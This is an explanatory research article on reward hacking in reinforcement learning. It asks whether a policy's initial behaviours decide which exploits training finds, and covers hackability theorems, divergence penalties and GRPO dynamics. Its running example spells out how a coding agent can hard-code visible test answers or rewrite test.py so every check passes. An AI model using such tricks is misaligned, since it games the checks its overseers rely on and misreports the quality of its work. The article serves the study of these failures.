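# Do the behaviours an agent can produce determine which reward exploits it finds?

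## What it means for an exploit to be within a policy's reach

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a reward function gives the outcome a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In most recent work, the policy is a large language model, whose actions are the text it writes and the commands it runs. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

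The true reward is a score that measures exactly the result the training's designers want. They seldom have such a score that they can compute thousands of times a day, so they train on a proxy reward, which is easier to compute and mostly rises and falls with the true one. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true reward, or that harm it. An exploit is one particular behaviour of this kind, and a loophole is the flaw in the proxy reward that the exploit uses.

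In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed reward hacking among five practical research problems, illustrating it with an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and therefore closes its eyes. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) listed around 60 examples. In one, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward was the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the block over.

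A reward function can have many loopholes, and an agent trained on it may exploit one, several or none of them. The open question is whether the reward alone determines which ones it exploits, or whether the agent's initial abilities and behaviour also matter.

### A coding agent that earns its reward from tests

Suppose a coding agent gets a folder with four files: a problem statement, an unfinished program, a list of test cases (inputs with their expected outputs) and a script, test.py, that runs the program on those cases. When the agent stops, the training system runs the script as the agent left it. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses a folder much like this one for a benchmark, and lets the agent view, edit and run everything in it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version with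 two files, an arithmetic puzzle and its checker, and lets the agent edit both.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the nth prime number, and the test cases cover the 1st, 5th, 10th and 100th primes. The agent can solve the problem by writing a function that finds primes. It can hard-code the visible answers, so that the function returns 2, 11, 29 and 541 for those four inputs and nonsense for the rest. Or it can rewrite the test file so that the check always returns True and even an empty program passes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, calls these two exploits visible-test overfitting and test-oracle tampering.

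The proxy reward is 1 in all three cases. The true reward is 1 only if the function is right for every n. Khalifa and colleagues define reward hacking as exactly this mismatch, a rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and they can apply the definition to the letter because an arithmetic puzzle has an exact and cheap check. For ordinary software nobody has such a check. Gabor and colleagues approximate one by holding back 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. A function that knows four primes will fail on a fifth. (The held-back tests are still a proxy, only a better one.)

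Studies draw the boundary of hacking in different places, so two of them can report different rates for identical behaviour. Opening the test cases is normal programming practice, and *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) does not count it as hacking. The same paper does count any edit to the tests, even when the agent's program is correct. Under the definition in *Countdown-Code*, such a rollout would be clean, since both rewards are 1. Gabor and colleagues have a separate category, undesirable but short of blatant hacking, for half-solutions such as a function that works by brute force for small n and returns a constant for large n.

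Hard-coding also differs in kind from rewriting the tests. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, recount an older distinction between reward tampering, where the agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, and reward gaming, where it gets an undeserved score while leaving that process intact. They find the distinction somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle forbid tampering whose effects it can detect. It is still useful for the coding agent because the two exploits need different permissions. Rewriting the tests requires write access, while hard-coding requires read access at most, and not even that if the problem statement includes worked examples the agent can copy.

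The term "reward hacking" can also refer to behaviour after training, as when an agent hard-codes answers for a customer and no reward is at stake. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on LessWrong, calls this "task gaming" and separates it from the exploitation of a misspecified reward. Whether a model has exploited a misspecified reward depends on the model, the reward it trained on and the true reward, so nobody can diagnose it from the behaviour alone. The post mentions speculation that even training on perfectly sound rewards could produce task gaming, by instilling a persistence that carries over to tasks the model cannot do. Benchmark results that show task gaming therefore don't establish how the agent came to behave that way.

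### Where the training examples come from

Before reinforcement learning, developers often put a language model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they train it to imitate good answers to a collection of prompts. The answers come from people or, very often, from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and the reward determines which of them training strengthens. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes this contrast as one between on-policy training, which samples rollouts from the model itself and assigns them some reward, and off-policy training, which relies on target outputs from an external source.

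A fine-tuning example in which somebody overrides test.py teaches the override, without any reward, to a model that would never have produced it on its own. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can strengthen the override only after the policy has produced it at least once.

This matters in practice because reinforcement learning usually follows fine-tuning, so it starts from whatever habits the model learned from the fine-tuning data. Developers do not always know what those data contain. Khalifa and colleagues describe a common practice of keeping only the demonstrations that pass the tests. If the teacher model passed by rewriting the tests, its demonstration is kept along with the legitimate ones.

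### Available, executable, sampled

"The agent could rewrite the tests" can mean three things.

An exploit being within a policy's reach can mean that the behaviour is *available*, in that the interface, tools and permissions allow it. For example, the agent may have write access to test.py. Availability is a property of the environment, so one can establish it without running the policy. Amodei and colleagues had something like this in mind when they wrote that a viable hack becomes more probable as the agent and its available strategies grow more complex. Skalse and colleagues build it into their formal definition, in which a proxy is hackable only relative to a given set of policies.

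Saying that an exploit is within a policy's reach can mean that it is *executable*, that is, the policy can carry it out when told to. A researcher can test this by asking the model to edit test.py so that the check always returns True, then inspecting the file.

"Within reach" can also mean that the behaviour is *sampled*, meaning that the policy produces it unprompted during training. The rate at which the policy does this before reinforcement learning begins is its propensity for the exploit.

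A small model with full write access may garble the edit, so that the script crashes and the reward is 0. The override is available to that model but not executable. A stronger model may write a flawless override on request but never touch the tests in thousands of ordinary attempts. In that case the override is available and executable, but the policy does not sample it. If the designers make test.py read-only, the override becomes unavailable, though the stronger model still has the skill to write it and may even keep attempting the edit. Only a working override that the agent makes unprompted guarantees that the override is available, executable and sampled.

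Each sense is hard to measure for a different reason. Permissions are easy to list, but the list may be wrong, since a designer may forget that the agent can also change the settings that decide which tests run. If the model refuses a request for the override, that does not show that it lacks the skill. Whether the policy "samples" an exploit depends on how long one trains, because the exploit's probability can be very small. If the override has a propensity of one in a million per rollout, the chance that it appears at least once in a training run of 100,000 rollouts is a little under 10%. At one in a thousand, the same run would contain about a hundred overrides.

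The low end of this scale is probably the most interesting. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines reward hacking as an agent pursuing the proxy, leaving a reference distribution of behaviours, and doing worse at the true objective. An exploit that fits this definition is uncommon at the start, because the designers would presumably have noticed a common one before training and fixed the tests.

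Availability can also be hard to tell apart from reward. Designers who want to stop the override can make the file read-only, which removes the behaviour, or they can let the agent edit freely and then grade with a fresh copy of the tests, which removes the reward for it. Both may well have the same effect on training. Researchers who take away a permission therefore have to report whether they changed the available behaviours or the reward.

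### Two accounts of what training finds

On the first account, which we can call the reward account, the reward's flaws and how much reward they offer determine what the agent learns. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) argues that the reward specifies the objective only in part, so training reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the reward, just as it would reinforce a real solution. Krakovna and colleagues likewise describe such behaviours as "caused by misspecification of the intended task" and not by a fault in the learning algorithm. If so, someone who wants to predict what will go wrong should study the tests. An honest attempt at the prime problem earns a reward of 1 only when the program is correct, whereas the override earns 1 every time, on every problem. Given enough training, any policy with write access should therefore drift towards the override, and policies should differ mainly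 in how soon they reach it.

The second account, the reach account, is that the reward may have many flaws and the policy's own behaviour determines which ones it exploits. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, states the general premise that the initial policy distribution constrains what training explores. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) applies this premise to exploits by policies trained against a judge, a language model that grades answers and so supplies the reward. Training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy samples it and the judge rewards it, so a list of the judge's flaws is not enough to predict which ones a policy will exploit.

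These accounts are closer than they look, because "any behaviour that satisfies the reward" has to mean any such behaviour that occurs, and no advocate of the reach account denies that it matters how much a behaviour is rewarded. They disagree about how many behaviours the agent tries. Some theorems show that certain learning algorithms converge on the best policy for a given reward, and if those theorems described real training, the starting policy would hardly matter in the end. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects that their conditions do not hold in practice. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real agents do not explore that thoroughly, and reward can only strengthen the kinds of action that the agent took. (Turner's main thesis, that trained agents will not come to value reward for its own sake, is a separate matter.)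 He also addresses the worry that an AI might hit its own reward button by accident early in training and learn to repeat it. He suggests limiting the behaviours available to the AI by keeping the button out of its way until it can model what pressing it does.

Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, but they add that the algorithm's ability also matters. A very good algorithm might find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong task, while a poorer one would miss that solution and end up closer to what the designer intended.

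"Reach selects among the flaws" is still too loose to test. It contains at least three claims, which can be true or false separately.

The claim that reach is necessary is nearly a truism in its weakest form, since training cannot strengthen behaviour that never occurs. A stronger version is that an exploit will not appear later in training if the starting policy's propensity for it is negligible. This could be false, because training changes the policy. An agent might first learn to read the test cases, which helps with honest debugging, and from there it is a short step to copying the expected outputs, which the starting policy never did. The stronger version is also hard to refute, because observing no exploits in a sample does not show that the propensity is negligible. If a policy makes no override in 1,000 trial attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the usual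 95% bound), which would average three overrides every four training steps at 250 rollouts per step.

The claim that reach is sufficient depends on what "reach" means. If it means only that an exploit is available, the claim implies that every policy with write access will learn the override, and it becomes no different from the reward account. A more distinctive version says that an exploit will come to dominate if the policy samples it and the reward function rewards it. A single exploit that met both conditions but stayed rare through a long run would count against this version. That could happen because many algorithms score an attempt against other attempts at the same problem, so an override gains little where honest solutions already succeed.

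**Reach determines which exploit spreads first.** Suppose an agent hard-codes in one attempt out of a hundred and overrides the tests in one out of ten thousand, and each success earns a reward of 1. Early in training, hard-coding will collect about a hundred times as many rewards. If the claim is right, it will spread first, even if the override would earn reward more reliably in the long run. Testing this properly requires two exploits where the more frequent one earns less reward per use. The claim also doesn't predict which exploit dominates in the end. Hard-coding might fill nearly every rollout, so that the policy stops trying anything else, or the override might survive at a low rate and displace hard-coding later.

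## Formal results on limiting the available policies

The most direct way to limit the behaviours an agent can produce is to rule out some policies. Skalse and colleagues asked when this makes a proxy reward safe to optimise. They proved one theorem about large sets of policies and another about finite sets.

Both theorems compare policies' returns, where a policy's return is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the return under one reward function while lowering it under the other. Otherwise, they are *unhackable* on that set.

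Some unhackable pairs are uninteresting. If both reward functions rank all policies in the same order, they are *equivalent*, and the proxy is as good as the true reward. If one of them gives every policy the same return, it is *trivial*, and optimising it achieves nothing. Designers would like a proxy between these extremes, one that leaves out some of what matters but never contradicts the true reward.

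### Solve, idle or tamper

Suppose the coding agent makes a single choice between three actions. Solving the problem has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1. Idling has a reward of 0 on both. Tampering with the tests has a proxy reward of 2 but a true reward of −1, because it leaves the customer with a broken program and a broken test suite. A policy assigns a probability to each action. Its true return is the probability of solving minus the probability of tampering, and its proxy return is the probability of solving plus twice the probability of tampering.

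| Policies allowed | Policy with the highest proxy return | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering | Always solve | 1 | 1 |
| Tampering at most 10% of the time | Solve 90%, tamper 10% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Any policy | Always tamper | 2 | −1 |

Without tampering, both returns equal the probability of solving, so the two rewards are equivalent. With the 10% cap they are hackable, because switching from always solving to solving 90% of the time and tampering 10% raises the proxy return from 1 to 1.1 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0.8. Under a cap of *c*, the best proxy policy has a proxy return of 1 + *c* and a true return of 1 − 2*c*, so the rewards are hackable for every *c* above zero. With a cap of one in a thousand, the true return falls by 0.002, which most designers would accept. Because hackability is a yes-or-no property, it does not distinguish this case from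 one where the agent always tampers.

### Large sets of policies

In longer tasks, visit counts take the place of the three probabilities. A policy's visit count for a state and an action is the expected number of times that it takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. Its return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the visit count:

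J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so the return is linear in the visit counts. If one policy's counts are halfway between those of two others, its return is halfway between theirs under any reward function.

Theorem 1 concerns sets of policies that contain an *open set*, meaning that they include some policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. On such a set, any unhackable pair of non-trivial reward functions is equivalent. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions.

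This follows from treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. From any starting point in the open set, small changes to the policy can move the point a little in any direction that the environment's dynamics permit. Because returns are linear in the visit counts, the points with the same true return form a flat surface, and so do the points with the same proxy return. If the two surfaces through the starting point cross, a small step in some direction raises one return and lowers the other. In the example, moving a little probability from solving to tampering is such a step. If the surfaces coincide but the returns increase on opposite sides, any step off the surface has this effect. In the only remaining case, the surfaces coincide and both returns increase on the same side. By linearity, the two rewards then rank all policies the same way, not just those near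 the starting point, so they are equivalent.

Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even without the bad or erratic policies that no competent training run would produce. The policies within any fixed margin of the best return contain an open set, and so do the policies that nearly always take the same action in each state.

Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover a language model with a fixed number of parameters. Such a model cannot adjust its behaviour independently in every context, so the policies it can represent form a thin surface within the space of all policies and contain no open set. For infinite policy sets that contain no open set, Skalse and colleagues give only two examples, one that allows a non-equivalent unhackable pair and one that does not.

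### Finite sets, and a correction

With a finite set of policies, a proxy can be unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 per room. If the robot must choose a definite set of rooms, it has eight policies. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is then unhackable, because no switch between policies raises one return while lowering the other. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns a higher proxy return than cleaning the other two rooms, but a lower true return.

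The guarantee for the two-room proxy no longer holds if the robot can randomise. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen gives a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 1. Cleaning the attic every time and the bedroom half the time gives 1.5 for both returns. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

Theorem 2 covers any finite set of policies whose visit counts are not all the same. For any such set and any reward function, there is a non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with respect to the original but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually turns the original reward function into its negative. This eventually reverses every ranking, so at some point two policies with different returns must first become tied. The reward function at that point has not yet reversed any ranking.

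*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this version of the theorem is slightly wrong. The theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one straight line. The simplest case where it fails is a set of two policies. Any other reward function must rank them the same way (equivalent), rank them the opposite way (hackable) or tie them (trivial). With three policies whose counts are not on a line, the proof can make two of them tie without making all three tie. The paper calls the correction minor, which seems right.

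Its main subject is errors in an agent's world model, a learned simulation of how the environment responds to the agent's actions. An agent that plans with an inaccurate world model can go wrong even if its reward function is perfect. The paper defines a world model as exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of at least one pair of policies. The proof of Theorem 1 does not carry over, because returns are not linear in the probabilities that make up a world model. The replacement proof compares, at each policy, the change that most rapidly raises the return predicted by the model with the change that most rapidly raises the true return. Where the directions of these changes differ, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they agree everywhere, the two rankings are identical. So on any set of policies that contains an open set, a world model is exploitable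 unless it is trivial or equivalent to reality. The same argument covers reward functions, which makes Theorem 1 a special case.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds that Theorem 2 has no counterpart for world models, but its counterexample is a set of three policies that every possible world model ranks in the same order, which leaves nothing to exploit. The paper also bounds how large a reversal can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, discounting gives an effective horizon of 10 steps, and the model's next-state probabilities are never off by more than 0.001 in total. If the model and reality then rank two policies in opposite orders, the difference in return between the policies cannot exceed about 0.1 both in the model and in reality, where the largest possible return is 10. This bound holds for every set of policies, so it depends on the model's accuracy and not on limiting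 the available policies.

### Deleting an action and staying close to a reference

Removing an action may look like a way around Theorem 1. Among all policies with three actions, those that never tamper lie on an edge, and an edge contains no open set. But they are also *all* the policies of a smaller problem whose only actions are solving and idling, and Theorem 1 applies to that problem afresh, provided that the agent still has a choice to make. (States that it can no longer reach simply drop out.)

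The smaller problem in the example is safe only because the two rewards have no other disagreement. Suppose there were a fourth action, hard-coding the visible answers, with a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1. Making the test file read-only would still remove tampering, but the rewards would be hackable. A policy that solves half the time and otherwise idles has a return of 0.5 on both rewards. Switching to one that solves 30% of the time, hard-codes 60% and idles 10% raises the proxy return to 0.9 but lowers the true return to 0.3. Removing actions prevents hacking only once the two rewards agree about everything that remains.

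Designers can also leave every action available but require the agent to stay close to a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over actions drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the new policy's probability divided by the reference's. If the reference gives every action some probability, the divergence is zero at the reference and changes continuously around it, so any small enough change to the reference stays within any positive limit on the divergence. The set of allowed policies therefore still contains an open set, and Theorem 1 applies. If the reference gives an action zero probability, any policy that uses it has infinite divergence, so the limit has the same effect as deleting the action.

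A KL budget thus behaves like the cap on tampering, except that its level depends on how often the reference policy tampers. With a budget of 0.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a reference that tampers once in a thousand attempts allows policies that tamper up to about 3.7% of the time. If the reference tampers once in a million attempts, the limit is about 1.2%, so a thousandfold drop in the reference's tampering rate lowers the cap only by a factor of about three.

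### A penalty that comes with a guarantee

Developers more often subtract a penalty from the reward than impose a hard budget. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the proxy is a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers, and the standard objective is the proxy return minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the reference policy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derived a penalty with a provable effect.

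Under Laidlaw's 2025 definition, an agent is hacking if optimising the proxy gives it a lower true return than a reference policy, here called the base policy, and the proxy correlates with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. The 90/10 policy, which has a true return of 0.8, is therefore hacking only if the base policy's true return was above 0.8.

Write *r* for the correlation, and measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned. Then:

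true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, which are their visit counts rescaled to add up to 1. The bound holds for every policy that takes only actions the base policy might take in the same state.

Suppose the base policy solves the task 50% of the time, idles 49% and tampers 1%. The correlation between proxy and true reward is then about 0.83, even though the proxy has a serious loophole. If a new policy solves 90% of the time, idles 9% and still tampers 1%, its proxy gain is 0.77 standard deviations and the divergence term is 0.44, so the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.39 (the actual gain is 0.77). A policy that always tampers has a proxy gain of 2.85, but its divergence term is about 5.5. The bound is therefore negative and does not guarantee an improvement, which is correct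 because the true return falls from 0.49 to −1.

The theorem does not guarantee that a policy with a positive bound exists. Using it also requires an estimate of *r*, which depends on the true reward that designers do not have. It also assumes there is a base policy worth staying near. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addresses the case where no such policy exists. Its method corrects the proxy itself by asking people to compare the behaviour the proxy produces with that of a mediocre reference policy.

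The penalty proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues compares visit counts, whereas the usual KL penalty compares action probabilities. The difference matters in long tasks, where small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost none of the penalties that compare action probabilities can guarantee a lower bound on true reward. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but they can differ for an agent that uses tools over many steps.

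The other change replaces KL with chi-squared, which penalises increases in behaviour that was rare under the base policy much more heavily. With a chi-squared budget of 0.1, the trained policy can tamper in about 1.1% of attempts if the base policy tampers once in a thousand, and in about 0.03% if the base policy tampers once in a million. KL and chi-squared budgets are not on a common scale, so only the effect of rarity is comparable. A low propensity for an exploit therefore gives far more protection under the chi-squared penalty than under KL.

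In the diabetes simulation, where returns are negative and higher is better, training on the proxy without a penalty lowered the true return from −72.6 thousand under the base policy to −599 thousand. With the best KL penalty on actions, the true return was −73.4 thousand, about the same as under the base policy. With the best chi-squared penalty on visit counts, it was −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand from training on the true reward. The two penalties differed less in a traffic simulation, where the KL penalty on actions also clearly improved on the base policy. These figures are for the best strength of each penalty, and choosing that strength requires access to the true reward, though Laidlaw and colleagues find that their visit-count penalty works over a wider range of strengths.

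### When the reward has heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can stay arbitrarily close to the reference policy in KL divergence and still collect an arbitrarily large proxy reward without being any more useful than the reference policy. The paper models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The result holds when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential.

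The construction takes all outputs with a proxy reward above some high threshold *t* and raises their total probability to 10/*t*. This adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward, however high the threshold. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rare those outputs were. If their original probability was 1/*t*³, a heavy tail, the divergence is about 0.15 nats at a threshold of 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats at a threshold of a million, so a high enough threshold gives the same gain with almost no divergence. If their probability fell exponentially with *t*, the divergence would stay at around 10 nats.

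If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy cannot have a much higher true return than the reference. All of the proxy gain therefore comes from error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The name is a little strong, because the true return need not fall below that of the reference policy.

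A limit on chi-squared divergence would exclude this policy. At a threshold of 1,000, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. More generally, the gain in average proxy reward is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy, so the trick fails whenever that standard deviation is finite. Kwa and colleagues point out, in a comment on an earlier version of the work by Laidlaw and colleagues, that comparing visit counts does not help if the divergence is still KL.

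They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the KL penalty makes the true return of the best policy grow without limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice, and without it the result can fail even for errors that average zero at every level of true reward.

To find out whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the space, so rarer and larger errors could still exist. Heavy-tailed errors cannot cause this failure when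 the reward has an upper limit, so a coding agent whose tests give a reward of 0 or 1 cannot fail in this way, although it can still tamper.

### Which exploits exist and which ones a learner finds

None of these theorems includes a learning algorithm. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path training takes through the set of policies, and they caution that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts reversals that training on the proxy would be very unlikely to produce. For example, if a dishwashing robot could solve climate change at the expense of the dishes, that policy would have a high true return and a low proxy return, which is enough to make the rewards hackable. Kwa and colleagues likewise acknowledge that although their low-divergence policies exist, whether training reaches one depends on the training dynamics. They think the divergence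 is more likely to grow along with the reward.

In the one-step example, "always tamper" has the highest proxy return whether the agent begins by tampering half the time or once in a billion attempts. The rewards are hackable in both cases, although the second agent may never tamper during training. Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work should weight hackability by the probability that optimisation encounters the policies in question.

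## How reinforcement learning finds an exploit by sampling

The probability that training encounters an exploit depends on the learning algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for language models, and its update is simple enough to work through by hand.

### One training step

Suppose the coding agent is training on the prime problem. A GRPO step has four parts:

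1. The policy writes a group of rollouts, here eight, for the same prompt.
2. The test script gives each rollout a reward of 0 or 1.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives each rollout's *advantage*.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make rollouts with positive advantages more probable and rollouts with negative advantages less probable.

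If r̄ is the group's mean reward and s its standard deviation, the advantage of rollout *i* is

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

and the parameters move in the direction

Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x)

where ∇ log π(y_i | x) is the change in the parameters that most rapidly raises the log-probability of rollout y_i on prompt x. A real training step adds this up over many prompts. Lyu and colleagues, for example, use 32 prompts with eight rollouts each, which makes 256 rollouts per step.

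Suppose seven of the eight attempts fail and the eighth passes by rewriting the test file. The eighth attempt then has an advantage of 2.47, and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.35. An honest solution would also have had an advantage of 2.47 if it had been the only attempt to pass, because the calculation uses only the rewards.

In general, if a share *q* of a group of eight earns the reward, each rewarded rollout has an advantage of

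√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*))

This is because its reward is 1 − *q* above the mean, and the standard deviation of the eight rewards is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7).

| Rewarded rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each rewarded rollout | Advantage of each unrewarded rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

In the first and last rows all rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the rewards do not change the policy. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls these zero-advantage groups and focuses mainly on problems too hard for the policy, where every attempt fails and training has no success to reinforce. The advantages are also zero when all eight rollouts override the tests.

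The update is a sum over the sampled responses in the group, so if none of them uses an exploit, the update does not directly favour it, however much reward it would have earned.

Training reinforces an exploit only if it earns more reward on average than the other attempts sampled for the same problem. Suppose a judge accepts an empty answer half the time. Where ordinary attempts succeed 70% of the time, the empty answer has a negative advantage on average and training suppresses it, but where they succeed only 20% of the time, training reinforces it. Exploits should therefore spread more easily on hard problems. Later experiments test this prediction.

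### From the first exploit to a common one

If the policy stayed fixed and produced an exploit with probability *p* on each rollout, a run of *N* rollouts would contain *Np* exploits on average. The chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Each run by Lyu and colleagues has 300 steps of 256 rollouts, or 76,800 rollouts.

| Exploits per rollout | Expected number in the run | Chance of at least one | Average wait for the first |
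|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 77 | almost 100% | 4 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.7 | 99.95% | 39 steps |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.77 | 54% | 391 steps |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.077 | 7% | 3,906 steps |

If an exploit occurs once in 100,000 rollouts, it could easily appear in one run and not in another with identical settings. Someone who repeats a run and sees no exploit has therefore learned little about whether the reward can be exploited.

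Lyu and colleagues report a real case close to the second row. They searched 174,760 responses from their starting policy for 14 kinds of degenerate answer, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct, and found 19 such answers, or about one in 9,200. At that rate, a training run should contain about eight. When they trained this policy against a judge known to accept such answers, it produced five, and none of the 14 kinds became common.

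At this rate, sampling finds the exploit easily, but a handful of rewarded exploits may not be enough to make it dominant, because each update changes the policy only slightly. After this early stage, the exploit's growth compounds, because each reward makes the exploit more likely and the next steps then contain more exploits to reward.

A toy model shows roughly how fast an exploit spreads. Suppose the policy can only fail or exploit, the exploit is still rare, and updates are small. Almost every exploiting rollout is then the only rewarded one in its group and raises the exploit's log-odds by about the same amount, so the log-odds grow at a rate proportional to the exploit's current frequency. An exploit at 2% doubles about twice as fast as one at 1%, and the first doubling takes roughly as long as all the later ones together. The training curve would stay flat for a long time and then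 rise suddenly, without any change in the mechanism.

In other runs, Lyu and colleagues used fine-tuning to make the exploits more common before reinforcement learning began. The exploits that took hold had been rewarded 234 to 804 times before onset, defined as a lasting rise of at least five percentage points in the share of successful exploits. The first exploit to take hold in each run was rewarded at 1.2 to 2.6 times the rate expected from the starting policy, which is consistent with its frequency already rising. Even the lowest count, 234 rewards in 76,800 rollouts, is an average of 0.3%, about 30 times the rate in the second row of the table. These counts come from one small model and one learning rate, so a run with larger updates might need far fewer rewards.

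### Does training only reweight what the policy already samples?

Training cannot directly reinforce an exploit that the policy never samples, but the policy may still learn it eventually. Researchers disagree about the same question for correct solutions. Some argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions that it already produced occasionally, while others argue that it also leads to solutions the model could not produce before. The dispute is relevant to exploits because GRPO treats a rewarded exploit and a rewarded solution alike.

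The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a certain problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1% but its pass@256 is 92%. Training that makes the solution reliable will raise pass@1 enormously and barely change pass@256. Researchers therefore treat pass@k at large *k* as a rough measure of what the model can reach at all. To estimate it, they draw *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

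pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. This is the chance that a random selection of *k* of the attempts includes a correct one. With one correct attempt out of ten, the estimated pass@5 is 0.5.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for reweighting. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, grew. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5% over 450 steps, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. Of 30 competition problems, a base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved. In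 a sample of programming problems, the base model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution to most of these problems. Yue and colleagues also concede that even random text would contain the right answer given an astronomically large number of attempts, but the base models they tested caught up with the models trained by reinforcement learning within about a thousand.

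This evidence is strong for the models and training runs examined, but it is mostly about which problems a model can solve. An exploit is a method, and pass@k could stay the same if a model began solving the same problems by a new method. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tracked methods directly. They invented an arithmetic with scrambled digits and fine-tuned versions of a small model to solve problems by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way at random. They then trained each version with GRPO on longer problems. The version with both methods learned which one suited each type of problem and exceeded 95% accuracy. The forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%. Training improved the methods the models already had but produced no new ones.

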